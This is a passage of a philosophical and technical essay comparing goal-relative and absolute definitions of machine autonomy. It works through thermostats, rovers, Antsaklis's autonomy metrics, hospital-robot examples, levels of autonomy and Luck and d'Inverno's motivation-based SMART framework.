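# Is machine autonomy relative to specified goals or absolute?

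## What do people mean when they call a machine autonomous?

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater or an air conditioner on and off to keep the room near a temperature that a person has set. It can then run for months without help. Some engineers and computer scientists call it autonomous, at least for the job of holding a temperature. Others disagree, because it only ever works toward a goal that somebody gave it.

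The same question arises for every machine that acts without a person directing each step, including driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, planetary rovers, and programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay on military robots, Scharre (2015) writes that "autonomous robot" can mean a vacuum cleaner to one person and a killer robot from a film to another. He attributes the confusion to people using one word for three separate things: whether a person can step in while the machine runs, how complex the machine is, and which task it has taken over. For example, a landmine and a toaster are both simple mechanical devices, and nobody steps in once either is active, but the landmine is more dangerous because of its task.

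Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, work the thermostat through as a small piece of mathematics, and their result helps to explain why people can look at the same device and disagree. Their thermostat controls an air conditioner and nothing else. It has no memory, and its program is two lines long: if the room's temperature T is at or above the chosen value θ, turn the air conditioner on; otherwise, turn it off. The goal is a room at or below θ within a time limit, 20 minutes in their example. They then define:

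- behaviour potential (BP): every course that the room's temperature can take under this program within the time limit, from any starting state;
- success potential (SP): those courses in BP that reach the goal in time;
- fulfilment: |SP| / |BP|, the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behaviour potential.

A fulfilment of 1 means the machine succeeds wherever it starts, without help. The thermostat scores 1 if its air conditioner can cool the hottest room in the range within the time limit. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that it is autonomous in the sense of needing no human input, but not in the sense of being capable of many interesting behaviours, because its behaviour potential is small. The score also applies only to this goal. The same device could not warm a cold room, because it has no heater to switch on.

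### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law or governance), so an autonomous thing is literally one that lives under a law it gives itself. Most people wouldn't claim that a thermostat does this. In everyday use the word has a weaker meaning, and Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish two senses of it in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. Self-sufficiency is the ability to get a task done without help; French speakers use *autonome* this way for a person who can live independently. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control while acting, as in an autonomous region within a state.

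A machine can be self-sufficient without being self-directed, and the reverse. NASA never fully used the early Mars rovers' capabilities for acting on their own. A failure would have been very costly and NASA did not fully trust those capabilities, so a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail. The rovers were high in self-sufficiency, relative to what NASA let them do, and low in self-directedness. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. NASA's policy held the rovers back, and NASA could have changed it without modifying the machines.

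The reverse mistake, called over-trust, is letting a machine run on its own in conditions that exceed its abilities. Bradshaw and colleagues mention that nobody designs a home thermostat to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A thermostat left alone there would be as self-directed as it was in the house, since nobody would be interfering with it, but it would fail at the job.

The split also appears in ordinary appliances. Goodrich and colleagues describe a clothes dryer with a moisture sensor that adjusts the heat as the clothes dry, unless a person forces it to a fixed setting. Forcing the setting removes the dryer's self-directedness, but the sensor works as well as before. A machine that is both highly capable and free to run itself can still be hard to work with. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that the people around such a machine may be unable to tell what it is doing, why, or when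 it will finish. What people know about a machine is separate from both its competence and its freedom.

Both senses leave open where the goal comes from. A rover that drove flawlessly for a year with no message from Earth would be highly self-sufficient and self-directed, even if it were visiting rocks that a scientist had picked before launch.

### Automation and autonomy, goals and means

One could reply that the thermostat is merely automated. Many writers distinguish automation from autonomy, but they draw the line in different places, so the thermostat counts as autonomous by some of their definitions but not by others.

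Goodrich and colleagues report a common definition of automation as a fixed pattern of action that a machine carries out whether or not it has the desired effect. A toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time is automated, while one that sensed how brown the bread was and stopped accordingly would have some autonomy. By this test, a thermostat also has some autonomy, since it measures the temperature and responds to it.

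Scharre reports a different usage, which distinguishes machines by their complexity. People tend to call old mechanical thermostats "automatic" and programmable ones, which follow rules, "automated". They sometimes reserve "autonomous" for machines such as the Nest learning thermostat, whose behaviour nobody could predict directly by inspecting the code. He adds that these categories have no clear boundaries. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, similarly calls a system autonomous if its task is so complex that programmers can no longer write out what it should do in each situation. Fire alarms and airbags don't meet this test, even though they act without human control. The entry also notes that "automated" properly describes an activity, so engineers automate driving rather than the car.

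The strictest definition of autonomy is in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard for AI vocabulary. A system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that works under such outside constraint is heteronomous. An ordinary thermostat is therefore automated but not autonomous. The same is true of many systems now sold as AI agents, because ISO/IEC define an AI agent as an *automated* entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals, without requiring it to be autonomous.

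As bidt points out, the ISO/IEC definition contradicts others in official use. acatech, the German academy of engineering, calls a system autonomous if it reaches a *predetermined* goal independently, adapting to the situation without human control or detailed programming. NIST, the American standards agency, states in its definition for unmanned vehicles that human operators or another system assign the goals. A driverless shuttle bus that finds its own way around a blocked street to a scheduled stop is autonomous under the acatech and NIST definitions, but automated under the ISO/IEC definition.

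A specified goal is an aim that a designer, operator or user has given to a system. Phrases like "its goal" can obscure the fact that several people contributed to that aim. The designer builds the system, and the operator is the person or organisation that runs it. A manufacturer's engineers decided that the thermostat would regulate temperature, and the householder who operates it chooses 20 degrees, so each supplies part of the specified goal. One organisation can fill both roles, as NASA partly did with its rovers, but the roles remain distinct because the designer determines what the machine can do, while the operator decides when to run it and for what purpose.

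A goal also differs from the means to it. Goodrich and colleagues note that some roboticists are content to call a robot autonomous if it can follow an order that doesn't specify the steps. Scharre's driverless car drives itself from A to B, but a person still chooses B. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Suppose a thermostat learns from a household's habits what temperature to hold at each hour. It sets its own goal if the goal is a temperature, but if the goal is the household's comfort, it only chooses the means to what its owner asked for. Whether it counts as autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition therefore depends on how one describes its goal.

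### The dispute

Some people think "autonomous" is an incomplete description of a machine until someone names the goal and the conditions, while others think certain systems are autonomous whatever task people give them.

The former camp means goal-relative autonomy, the ability to achieve stated goals under stated conditions without outside intervention. Scharre thinks it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the task, and Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, bases his definition on a system's ability to achieve goals under uncertainties. Bradshaw and colleagues, who also belong to this camp, argue that no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation, while even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if the task is narrow enough. Their human example is a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous but who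 depends on his team for much of what he does.

Absolute autonomy is a property that a system has or lacks, whatever its task. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, attribute it to agents that generate their own goals. They are partly reacting against looser uses of the word. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2002) complain that people call any agent "autonomous" if it behaves flexibly and overcomes obstacles, without identifying anything inside the agent that makes it autonomous.

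Bradshaw and colleagues call this position absolute and interpret it as treating autonomy as self-sufficiency. That interpretation is open to doubt, because a machine could complete every task it received without help and never originate one. Goal generation seems to fit neither of their two senses of autonomy well, which may be one reason the two camps misunderstand each other.

Some of the disagreement is about words. ISO/IEC's term "automated" (working without human intervention under specified conditions) is close to Scharre's "autonomous", so an engineer could switch from one vocabulary to the other without changing any belief about any machine. But philosophers also use "autonomy" for something persons have that makes them responsible for what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* contrasts this stronger notion with the technical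 one in robotics, which is relative and comes in degrees. Agreeing on definitions would not settle whether a machine could have the stronger kind.

### "Independent agent"

People often call a machine that seems autonomous an "independent agent", a phrase at least as ambiguous as "autonomous". Franklin and Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* distinguishes two common uses of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission, as an estate agent does for a seller. "Independent" is also ambiguous, so people who call a system an independent agent may mean any of the following.

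**It acts without intervention.** An intervention is an input from a person or another system that the machine needs during operation to reach its goal. The thermostat is autonomous in this sense.

**It has ends of its own.** Whether a machine fits this description depends on what counts as its "own". For Franklin and Graesser, an autonomous agent keeps sensing its surroundings and acting on them to further an agenda of its own, and its actions influence what it will sense later. They count an agenda as the agent's own even if another agent designed it in, so they accept that a thermostat qualifies, as does a bacterium. A payroll program does not, because its output would not normally affect what it senses later. They also imagine an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George says, and who consults him before every act. They class it as pursuing its own agenda, though they admit it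 is a borderline case. A stricter definition would require ends that no designer, operator or user supplied. The thermostat would fail that test, and so would George's follower if somebody built the drive into it.

**It is responsible for its acts separately from its operator.** This sense concerns whom people may blame, punish or sue. On the classical "thick" view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral agent needs knowledge about the world, the ability to act in it, the ability to act on reasons, and a capacity to be influenced by suffering or joy. Legal liability can require less, since a business can owe money in its own name without feeling anything. In the view of Bradshaw and colleagues in 2013, people hold only people, not machines, responsible for consequences.

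Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A dog left in a garden acts without intervention and has ends that nobody gave it, but when it digs up the neighbour's roses, the neighbour holds the owner responsible. A company is liable for its own debts but cannot sign a cheque unless a person acts for it. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responsibility implies autonomy but autonomy does not imply responsibility, so a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility.

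Reports about software need the same care. Suppose the logs show that a program worked through the night and sent forty emails with no input from anyone. This is evidence that it acted without intervention. To learn whether it had a goal of its own in sending them, we would have to find out where the goal came from. Who is responsible for the emails depends on law and morals, and the logs contain no information about either.

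## What does it mean to be autonomous with respect to a goal?

A definition of autonomy as relative to goals and conditions should be precise enough for two people to check a machine against it and agree. Antsaklis, a control engineer at the University of Notre Dame, has tried to provide one. In his Definition 1, a system S is autonomous with respect to a set of goals G under a set of uncertainties U if it can achieve every goal in G, in the presence of every uncertainty in U, without external intervention. The uncertainties are the things about the system and its surroundings that could vary and affect whether it reaches those goals.

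One of Antsaklis's examples is cruise control, whose goal is to hold a car at a roughly constant speed. The uncertainties include the road's slope and surface, gusts of wind, and engine temperature. A typical system holds the speed unless the road is too steep, and then the driver has to take over. The system is therefore autonomous with respect to this goal on gentle slopes but not on steep ones. In his view, there is no further question of whether cruise control is "really" autonomous.

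The uncertainties matter as much as the goals. If engineers knew everything that would happen to a machine, they could write out its actions in advance, and it would never need to respond to anything. Antsaklis compares a train that runs between airport terminals with a car driving across a city. Both carry passengers, but the train runs on fixed rails that nobody crosses, and the main thing that varies is how passengers get on and off. The car has to deal with pedestrians, weather, and other drivers who change lanes without warning.

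Definition 1 allows a goal to include a probability, such as staying stable 95 per cent of the time, so a machine need not be perfect, but it must be able to repeat its performance over extended periods. The definition does not specify how the machine reaches its goals. A strip of metal that bends with heat and a neural network can be equally autonomous if they achieve the same goals under the same uncertainties. Antsaklis reserves words like "smart" and "intelligent" for describing the means.

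### The comparison with "optimal"

Antsaklis thinks "autonomous" works like "optimal". A route is optimal by some criterion, such as using the least fuel, and within some constraints, such as avoiding toll roads. If someone calls a route optimal without naming a criterion, we learn almost nothing, because anything is optimal with respect to something. If the constraints are so tight that no route satisfies them, there is no optimal route. Similarly, if uncertainties are so large that no way of controlling a given machine would achieve its goals, better software would not make it autonomous with respect to them.

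This explains how Antsaklis uses the word, but it doesn't prove that everyone has to use it that way. Not every property needs a criterion. An animal, for example, is alive or dead whether or not we name a goal. Antsaklis requires goals for a practical reason, writing that autonomy for its own sake "is not interesting, if we want to build useful engineering systems". In a 2019 technical report, *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*, he had made the stronger claim that a system exhibits autonomous behaviour *only* while it is achieving goals. The 2020 paper limits this to autonomous behaviour "of interest". He may not have intended the change to matter, but the later wording leaves room for autonomy that does not depend on goals and that engineers have no use for.

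### More goals or more conditions

For a given G and U, a machine either satisfies Definition 1 or it doesn't, but the definition also lets us compare machines. One machine is more autonomous than another if it achieves the same goals under a larger set of uncertainties, or more goals under the same uncertainties. For example, a controller that corrects errors by one fixed rule can keep a machine stable only while the machine's properties stay fairly constant. A controller that retunes itself can keep the machine stable through larger changes, so it is more autonomous with respect to stability.

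To compare machines that differ in both respects, Antsaklis multiplies two measures:

L = M_G × M_U

L is the level of autonomy. M_G measures the set of goals and should reflect their importance, complexity and number. M_U measures the set of uncertainties and should reflect their size, frequency and number. He also describes L as performance times robustness.

An invented example illustrates what this formula can and can't do. A hospital has two robots. The staff have ten chores they might want done, and ten conditions might hold on a given day, such as a crowded corridor, a wet floor or a broken lift. Robot A can do four of the chores (carrying medicines, meals, linen and waste) under all ten conditions. Robot B can do all ten chores, which include mopping the floors, but only under four of the conditions. If every chore and every condition counts as 1, then:

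- robot A: L = 4 × 10 = 40
- robot B: L = 10 × 4 = 40

The scores are equal, but the hospital could not swap one robot for the other. If the lift breaks, only robot A can deliver the medicines, because robot B can't cope with that condition. On a quiet day, only robot B can mop. Of the 100 possible pairings of a chore with a condition, each robot can handle 40, but they have only 16 in common. Neither robot dominates the other, meaning that neither can do everything the other can.

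Now suppose the hospital decides that carrying medicines should count double. Both robots can do this, so M_G rises by 1 for each. Robot A now scores 5 × 10 = 50 and robot B scores 11 × 4 = 44. If the hospital doubles mopping instead, robot A stays at 40 and robot B rises to 44. The ranking reverses although neither robot has changed, because the score depends partly on what the hospital values.

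Some comparisons don't depend on such choices. A third robot that did robot A's four chores and four more, under all ten conditions, would score higher than robot A whatever positive weights the hospital gave the chores. Antsaklis acknowledges that comparison is fairly straightforward when systems have the same goals and more complex when they don't. The formula gives a number in both cases, so the difference is easy to forget.

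One machine can also have many values of L, because it may achieve a few goals under many uncertainties or many goals under few uncertainties. Antsaklis suggests finding the maximum by trying different sets of goals, matching each with the largest set of uncertainties under which the machine can achieve those goals. This comes close to an absolute measure, since it gives each machine a single number that doesn't depend on the job it is doing. However, the number still depends on the measures of importance and complexity, so robot B's maximum could change if the hospital changed its mind about how important mopping is.

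### Counting the help a machine needs

Antsaklis also gives a definition he calls equivalent, based on the help a system needs. Under this Definition 2, a system is autonomous with respect to goals G under a set of outside interventions I if it can achieve all the goals with only those interventions. His example is a home thermostat whose goal is to keep people comfortable while using as little energy as possible. Residents have to adjust a simple thermostat when they go out, come back or go to sleep. A smart one that detects whether anyone is home can achieve the same goal with less help, so it is more autonomous.

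Taken literally, Definition 2 is very permissive. An ordinary car is autonomous with respect to reaching the station under the intervention of a driver who does all the steering and braking. Everything therefore depends on how much help the set I contains. To measure this, Antsaklis assumes that the uncertainty a system can cope with is inversely proportional to the intervention it needs, and he takes the constant to be 1:

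M_I × M_U = 1

It follows that M_U = 1 / M_I, and substituting this into L = M_G × M_U gives:

L = M_G / M_I

The formula breaks down for a machine that needs no intervention. The natural value of M_I is then 0, so no value of M_U makes the product 1, and calculating L would require dividing by zero. This is awkward because Definition 1 requires an autonomous system to need no intervention.

In an appendix, Antsaklis avoids the zero by giving "minimum or no intervention" the value 0.1, but the scores then depend heavily on that number. With 0.01, the most autonomous car in his example would score 1,000 instead of 100. Using one value for both minimum and no intervention also gives the same score to a car that needs rescuing once a year and a car that never does. And because M_U is 1 / M_I, every machine that needs no help gets the same M_U. The airport train would then be rated as handling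 as much uncertainty as a driverless taxi that never needed help, which contradicts Antsaklis's own comparison of trains and cars.

The appendix applies these formulas to the car industry's SAE scale, which runs from 0 to 5, where 5 is full autonomy. Antsaklis uses the same goal for every level, driving as well as a human under any normal road conditions, so M_G is always 10. He chooses values of M_U for each level, then shows the results of instead choosing values of M_I in roughly even steps.

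| SAE level | M_U | L = 10 × M_U | M_I, chosen separately | L = 10 / M_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

Both methods put the levels in the same order but give different distances between them, so the order deserves more trust than the numbers. A level 4 car has 80 per cent of the autonomy of a level 5 car by one method and 5 per cent by the other. The two sets of values also don't satisfy M_I × M_U = 1, since the product at level 4 is 16.

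A simpler method would be to fix a list of conditions and count how many the machine handles alone and how many require help. Suppose testers agree on 20 road conditions, and a car handles 15 alone but needs help in the other 5. The two counts always add up to 20, and a car that never needs help scores 20 and 0, with no division by zero. The count would still apply only to driving, and the testers would still have to decide which conditions to list.

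### Autonomous from whom?

Definition 1 excludes intervention by humans or other systems without distinguishing among them. Software agent researchers have paid more attention to who intervenes, because their programs often deal with several people and other programs at once.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, calls autonomy a relational concept. He treats autonomy from the environment and autonomy from other agents as separate. An agent is autonomous from its environment when its behaviour isn't simply dictated by the latest stimulus. He also distinguishes executive autonomy, roughly freedom over how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, roughly freedom over which goals to have. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, add that the relation concerns a particular goal and a resource needed for it. An agent is either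 autonomous from another party for that resource or dependent on that party.

A hospital robot that can't open doors depends on the nurses to reach a ward. If the hospital gives it an electronic pass, the robot depends instead on whoever issues the pass. This fits Castelfranchi and Falcone's further observation that belonging to an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by providing powers and resources.

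In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin (2002) list three ways other parties can intervene: changing the agent's environment, influencing its beliefs, and taking part in decisions about which goals or subgoals it should pursue. They think no agent can be completely free from all three with respect to any goal. So they focus on decisions, and define an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue it is free from intervention by any other agent. The definition covers only goals that the agent is actively using its capabilities to pursue.

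Barber and Martin therefore judge autonomy one goal at a time. A thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range, but it does not autonomously choose the set point. They think people who argue about whether thermostats are autonomous are really arguing about which of these goals matters more. That seems right about many such arguments, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks choosing goals is different in kind from achieving them.

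Barber and Martin's definition can also give a different result from Antsaklis's for the same system, because theirs concerns self-directedness and his concerns self-sufficiency. Antsaklis mentions a bacterium that can reach a light under normal circumstances but needs help when there is an unexpected obstacle. Removing the obstacle is an external intervention, so by his definition the bacterium is not autonomous with respect to reaching the light when obstacles are among the uncertainties. For Barber and Martin, removing an obstacle changes the environment but not the agent's decisions, so it doesn't reduce autonomy in their main sense. The results are reversed for the early Mars rovers. Antsaklis's definition depends on the help a system *needs*, so a rover that could have driven itself would be autonomous with respect to that goal even while engineers directed its every move. By Barber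 and Martin's definition it had little autonomy, because other people were making its decisions.

Definitions of autonomy differ in whom or what they relate the agent to. Barber and Martin note that researchers often understand an agent's autonomy as freedom from human control, which suits a program with a single user but not a group of programs working far from any human. Bradshaw and colleagues report that Brainov and Hexmoor measure autonomy by an agent's independence from its physical environment or its social group. Goodrich and colleagues observe that many definitions for human-robot teams combine something the robot can do with its relationship to a human partner, and they cite Hexmoor's description of autonomy as "a social notion" as part of this pattern. One such definition, by Harbers, Peeters and Neerincx, involves the time between interactions, the robot's obedience, and how informative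 the robot is.

Huber (1999), in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, tries to measure an agent's independence by counting the layers of reasoning and representation between an outside influence and the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions or plans. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, which such programs represent explicitly. If an influence can take several routes, Huber uses the shortest. An agent that adopts every goal it receives has no layers protecting its goals, while one that first checks each request against its beliefs has more. Scores range from zero, where outsiders have direct control, to infinity, where they have no influence. Huber remarks that an agent with an infinite score would probably be completely sociopathic. Huhns and Singh, whom he cites, call this extreme "absolute autonomy". They mean that the agent ignores all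 other agents, which is different from saying that it is autonomous whatever its task.

Adding the other party to Definition 1 gives a relation with four places:

**System S is autonomous from party P with respect to goals G under conditions U.**

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a city without help from the customer, but contacts a remote support centre whenever it meets roadworks. With respect to delivering parcels, it is autonomous from the customer, but it is autonomous from the support centre only on streets without roadworks. Someone who calls the robot "autonomous" and someone who says "a person is driving it half the time" could both be right, if they have different parties and conditions in mind. Definition 1 as Antsaklis wrote it is the special case in which P includes everyone and everything outside the system.

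### Fully autonomous systems and soldiers

It is hard to see what "fully autonomous" could mean in a relation with four places. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force that advised the US Department of Defense, concludes that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is. The task force worried that images of computers making independent decisions and acting out of control were discouraging the military from using machines that worked. It recommended that commanders think of autonomy in terms of collaboration between people and machines, and stop treating it as an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle.

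The task force's two main reasons are that humans supervise every autonomous system at some level and that designers write limits on its actions into its software. The task force also appeals to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that the actions of a program or robot depend on the information it has, the time available for computation and the limitations of its algorithms. It infers that the designers fix how independent an unmanned vehicle can be. Bradshaw and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that nobody is competent at everything.

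These arguments work against different meanings of "fully autonomous". If it means achieving every goal under every condition, the argument from competence is enough, and hardly anyone would disagree. If it means acting without any supervision, the claim is about how armed forces ran their systems in 2012, and it could become false. A supervised system can still be autonomous with respect to its goals, because supervision doesn't require intervention. An officer who watches a drone for a whole flight without touching the controls is supervising it, yet the drone may satisfy Definition 1 for that flight.

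None of this refutes absolute autonomy. A soldier follows orders, relies on others for food and ammunition, and can't do every job in the army, but most people would still say that she governs her own life in a way that a drone doesn't. Her dependence on her unit doesn't count against autonomy in that sense. Neither do Simon's limits, since people also have limited information, time and ways of reasoning. The board and Bradshaw and colleagues have a good case that nothing has unlimited *goal-relative* autonomy, which is a narrower claim than the slogan.

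Bradshaw and colleagues point out that it is a practical mistake to treat autonomy as a "widget", a component that one could buy and install. They see it as an idealised description of how the machine, the work and the situation interact. Even when a household robot does its task "on its own", a person still has to set its goals and monitor its progress. Similarly, Antsaklis argues that a car and its driver together have a high level of autonomy because they can stay in their lane through wind and hills, while the car without the driver has a lower level. Before asking how autonomous a system is, we have to decide whether the people working with it are part of the system or outside it.

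### Single scales of levels

Many organisations rank machines by level of autonomy. The SAE scale for cars is one example, and Antsaklis mentions another, a 0-to-10 scale that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed for unmanned aircraft. The Defense Science Board told the Department of Defense to stop using such levels.

The board traces much of the practice to a misreading of early work that Thomas Sheridan did for NASA. Sheridan listed ways a human and a computer can share work, to give people a vocabulary for describing their interaction at a given moment. Later readers treated the list as a series of ascending levels, assuming that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, that each level is a discrete stage more difficult than the one below, and that progress means reaching higher levels.

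A real mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at the same time, and each can have a different level of autonomy. An unmanned aircraft might fly itself between waypoints while an operator points its camera and a commander chooses the next target. Its navigation would be at a high level and its camera at a low one, so the aircraft as a whole would have no single level. The board found that programmes organised around levels concentrated on adding functions to the machine and neglected how people would work with it. The resulting designs were brittle and needed extra staff when something unexpected happened. The board proposed that designers instead state explicitly which functions belong to the human and which to the computer, and allow this division to change between mission phases and between ranks of command.

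Bradshaw and colleagues, who call the usefulness of levels a myth, object that levels don't always form a clear order. It isn't always clear which of two actions ranks higher, and a machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness. The two hospital robots have the same problem even without that distinction. Robot A copes with more conditions and robot B does more chores, so ranking either one higher would hide the fact that neither can replace the other.

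A scale can still be useful despite these objections. Antsaklis calls the SAE levels a useful descriptive classification, and he applies them by holding the goal constant and letting only the uncertainties grow, which suggests that a scale is defensible under those conditions. If each level includes all the conditions of the level below, a higher level means more autonomy with respect to driving. Problems arise when people use one scale for machines with different goals, or give a single level to a machine whose functions need different amounts of help. Scales for AI agents that work on very different tasks have the same problem.

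Pittman (2024) argues in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* that autonomous systems are harder to interact with or stop when people do not clearly understand what the systems can do. A measure based on observed behaviour would help someone who has no access to an unfamiliar machine's design. However, behaviour alone often leaves the goal uncertain. A robot standing still beside a door might be guarding it successfully or failing to get through it. The robot is autonomous with respect to the first goal but not the second.

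### Is everything autonomous relative to some goal?

Bradshaw and colleagues remark that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. This suggests an objection to treating autonomy as relative to a goal. If everything is autonomous with respect to some goal, calling a machine autonomous with respect to a goal may seem to tell us nothing about it.

Definition 1 makes the premise easy to prove. If a machine has failed some of its tests, we can remove from U every condition in which it failed, and the machine is then autonomous with respect to the same goals under the remaining conditions. If it failed in every condition, we can remove all the goals from G instead. Any machine, even a broken one, then meets the definition because there is no goal that it fails to achieve.

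Suppose the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner promises that it will clean a house for a month without help. In tests it gets stuck on rugs, and the maker announces that it is autonomous in houses without rugs. This narrower claim may be true, and a customer with bare floors may find it useful, but the tests no longer support the original promise. If the maker can exclude the conditions that caused each failure, no test could count against the machine.

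To answer this objection, people must fix the goals and conditions before the test. They should also fix how often the machine has to succeed and what counts as an intervention, since a maker could otherwise decide that lifting the machine off a rug was maintenance. The machine can then fail, so a pass is informative. The objection is right that "autonomous" tells us very little without a goal, as people who hold the relative view have argued. Naming the goal makes the word informative, just as "near the station" tells us where a house is even though everything is near something.

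Fixing the terms in advance still allows trivial goals. Suppose the goal, announced before the test, is to reach the bottom of a pond. A stone thrown into the water does this without help, in wind and rain and in clear or muddy water, so it satisfies Definition 1 as written. Even if the goal is so trivial that M_G is close to zero, the stone would count as slightly autonomous, and it seems wrong to call it autonomous at all.

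Antsaklis could better explain why a stone is not autonomous by appealing to his claim that every autonomous system is a control system, with a decision mechanism that typically uses sensors and feedback. A stone has no such mechanism. But this answer is not fully consistent with his claim that his definition does not involve the means by which a system achieves its goals. Either stones qualify as autonomous, or the definition needs a minimal requirement about means, such as Barber and Martin's condition that an agent actively uses its capabilities to pursue the goal. Adding the requirement seems better. It would require little change to the relative view, because a thermostat would still qualify.

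People also use machines for goals the machines weren't tested on. The Defense Science Board found that deployed forces often used unmanned systems in ways that the engineers had not anticipated and the official requirements did not cover. A test fixed before deployment supports a claim about the goals and conditions in the test. When soldiers find a new use for the machine, G and U change, and the old result doesn't cover the new use. They need a new test, or at least a reason to think that the new conditions resemble the old ones.

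The reply also assumes that the goal stays the same during the test. If a machine abandoned its assigned goal G halfway through and successfully pursued a different one, the testers would correctly record a failure with respect to G. But the four-place relation gives them no way to record whether the machine had malfunctioned or had chosen the new goal itself.

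## Does generating its own goals make a machine autonomous outright?

If a machine drops its assigned goal and pursues another, it may have a fault, or it may have generated the new goal itself. On the absolute view, this difference decides whether the machine is autonomous. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe argue for that view in *Autonomy*. They hold that an agent either can generate its own goals or can't, and that if it can, it is autonomous whatever it is doing. They start from the Greek roots of "autonomy" and reason that self-government requires the ability to produce one's own rules for living, which they take to be goals in a computer system.

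### Where goals start

Luck and colleagues' framework, SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types), defines "agent" very broadly, as an object that serves somebody's goal. When a person cuts a steak with a knife, the knife is that person's agent for that task, even though nobody thinks the knife wants anything. An unused cup is only an object. If Steve weighs down his papers with it, it becomes Steve's agent, and if Mark then pours tea into it, it becomes Mark's.

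Agents in this sense adopt goals from other agents. A delivery robot might adopt its goal from a dispatcher, who adopted it from a customer. If every agent adopted its goals from another, the chain would go back forever. Luck and colleagues avoid this regress by defining autonomous agents as agents that generate goals from their own motivations, and every chain of adoption starts with one of them.

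Goals must start somewhere, but the regress argument doesn't establish where. The delivery robot's goal plausibly started with the customer, who was hungry. If engineers built a robot that seemed to produce its own goals, we would still have to decide whether those goals started with the robot or with the engineers.

SMART describes everything by four sets: attributes, capabilities, goals and motivations. The definitions are then short.

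- An object is anything with capabilities.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

Under these definitions, because a set either has a member or it doesn't, nothing can be slightly autonomous, or autonomous for one task but not for another.

### How a motivation produces a goal

Luck and colleagues define a motivation as a desire or preference that doesn't derive from anything further and that characterises the agent. Their example is greed. Greed is not a goal, because it doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. Greed is then the reason for the robbery, which is one way to satisfy it. Another greedy person might apply for a job at the bank instead.

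They represent each motivation as ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number for its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed (True) or variable (False). Hunger is variable because it grows while the agent goes without food and falls when the agent eats. A designer can require a motivation to exceed a threshold before the agent acts on it, or have the agent act on its strongest motivation. The agent then searches a stored list of known goals for those that would best satisfy its motivations, leaving out any that conflict with its current goals.

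Imagine a robot that looks after a greenhouse for a plant nursery. Its programmers have given it two motivations:

- ⟨plant care, 60, True⟩, which always has a strength of 60;
- ⟨hunger, v, False⟩, where v is 100 minus the battery's charge in per cent.

At 70 per cent charge, hunger is 30. Plant care is stronger, so the robot retrieves the goal of watering the driest bed. Once the charge drops below 40 per cent, hunger exceeds 60, and the robot retrieves the goal of reaching its charger. The goal can change even if the bed is just as dry and the charger just as near as before, because the robot's internal state has changed. Luck and colleagues introduce motivations to explain such differences.

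### Depending on other agents

Suppose the greenhouse robot can't open the water valve and has to wait for a gardener. By Antsaklis's definition, it isn't autonomous with respect to watering, because it needs an intervention. By Luck and colleagues' definition, it is still autonomous, because the goal of watering came from its own motivations. They give the example of an academic who can't finish a paper alone and has to persuade a colleague to adopt his goal. Unlike a cup, the colleague can refuse, because an autonomous agent adopts another agent's goal only when doing so serves its own motivations.

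An autonomous agent may decide to follow someone else's direction, as people do when they defer to an expert. Luck and colleagues think the agent stays autonomous because it submits for its own reasons.

They nevertheless accept independence as a practical approximation to autonomy. Their own definition offers nothing to measure, but independence comes in degrees, so engineers can measure and adjust it. They also advise against being dogmatic, and conclude that whether a system is called autonomous matters little if it is as robust and flexible as its users want.

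The approximation works only where independence and goal generation go together, and often they don't. A clothes dryer with a moisture sensor finishes its work unaided but has no motivations. A patient who can't leave her bed needs nurses for almost everything, yet she decides whom to see and what to read. The difference also matters for safety. Luck and colleagues warn that autonomy in their strong sense could be very dangerous in systems that control tanks or missiles. Measuring only how long a missile system ran without help would not show whether it could generate goals.

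### Is "reach the charger" a generated goal or a subgoal?

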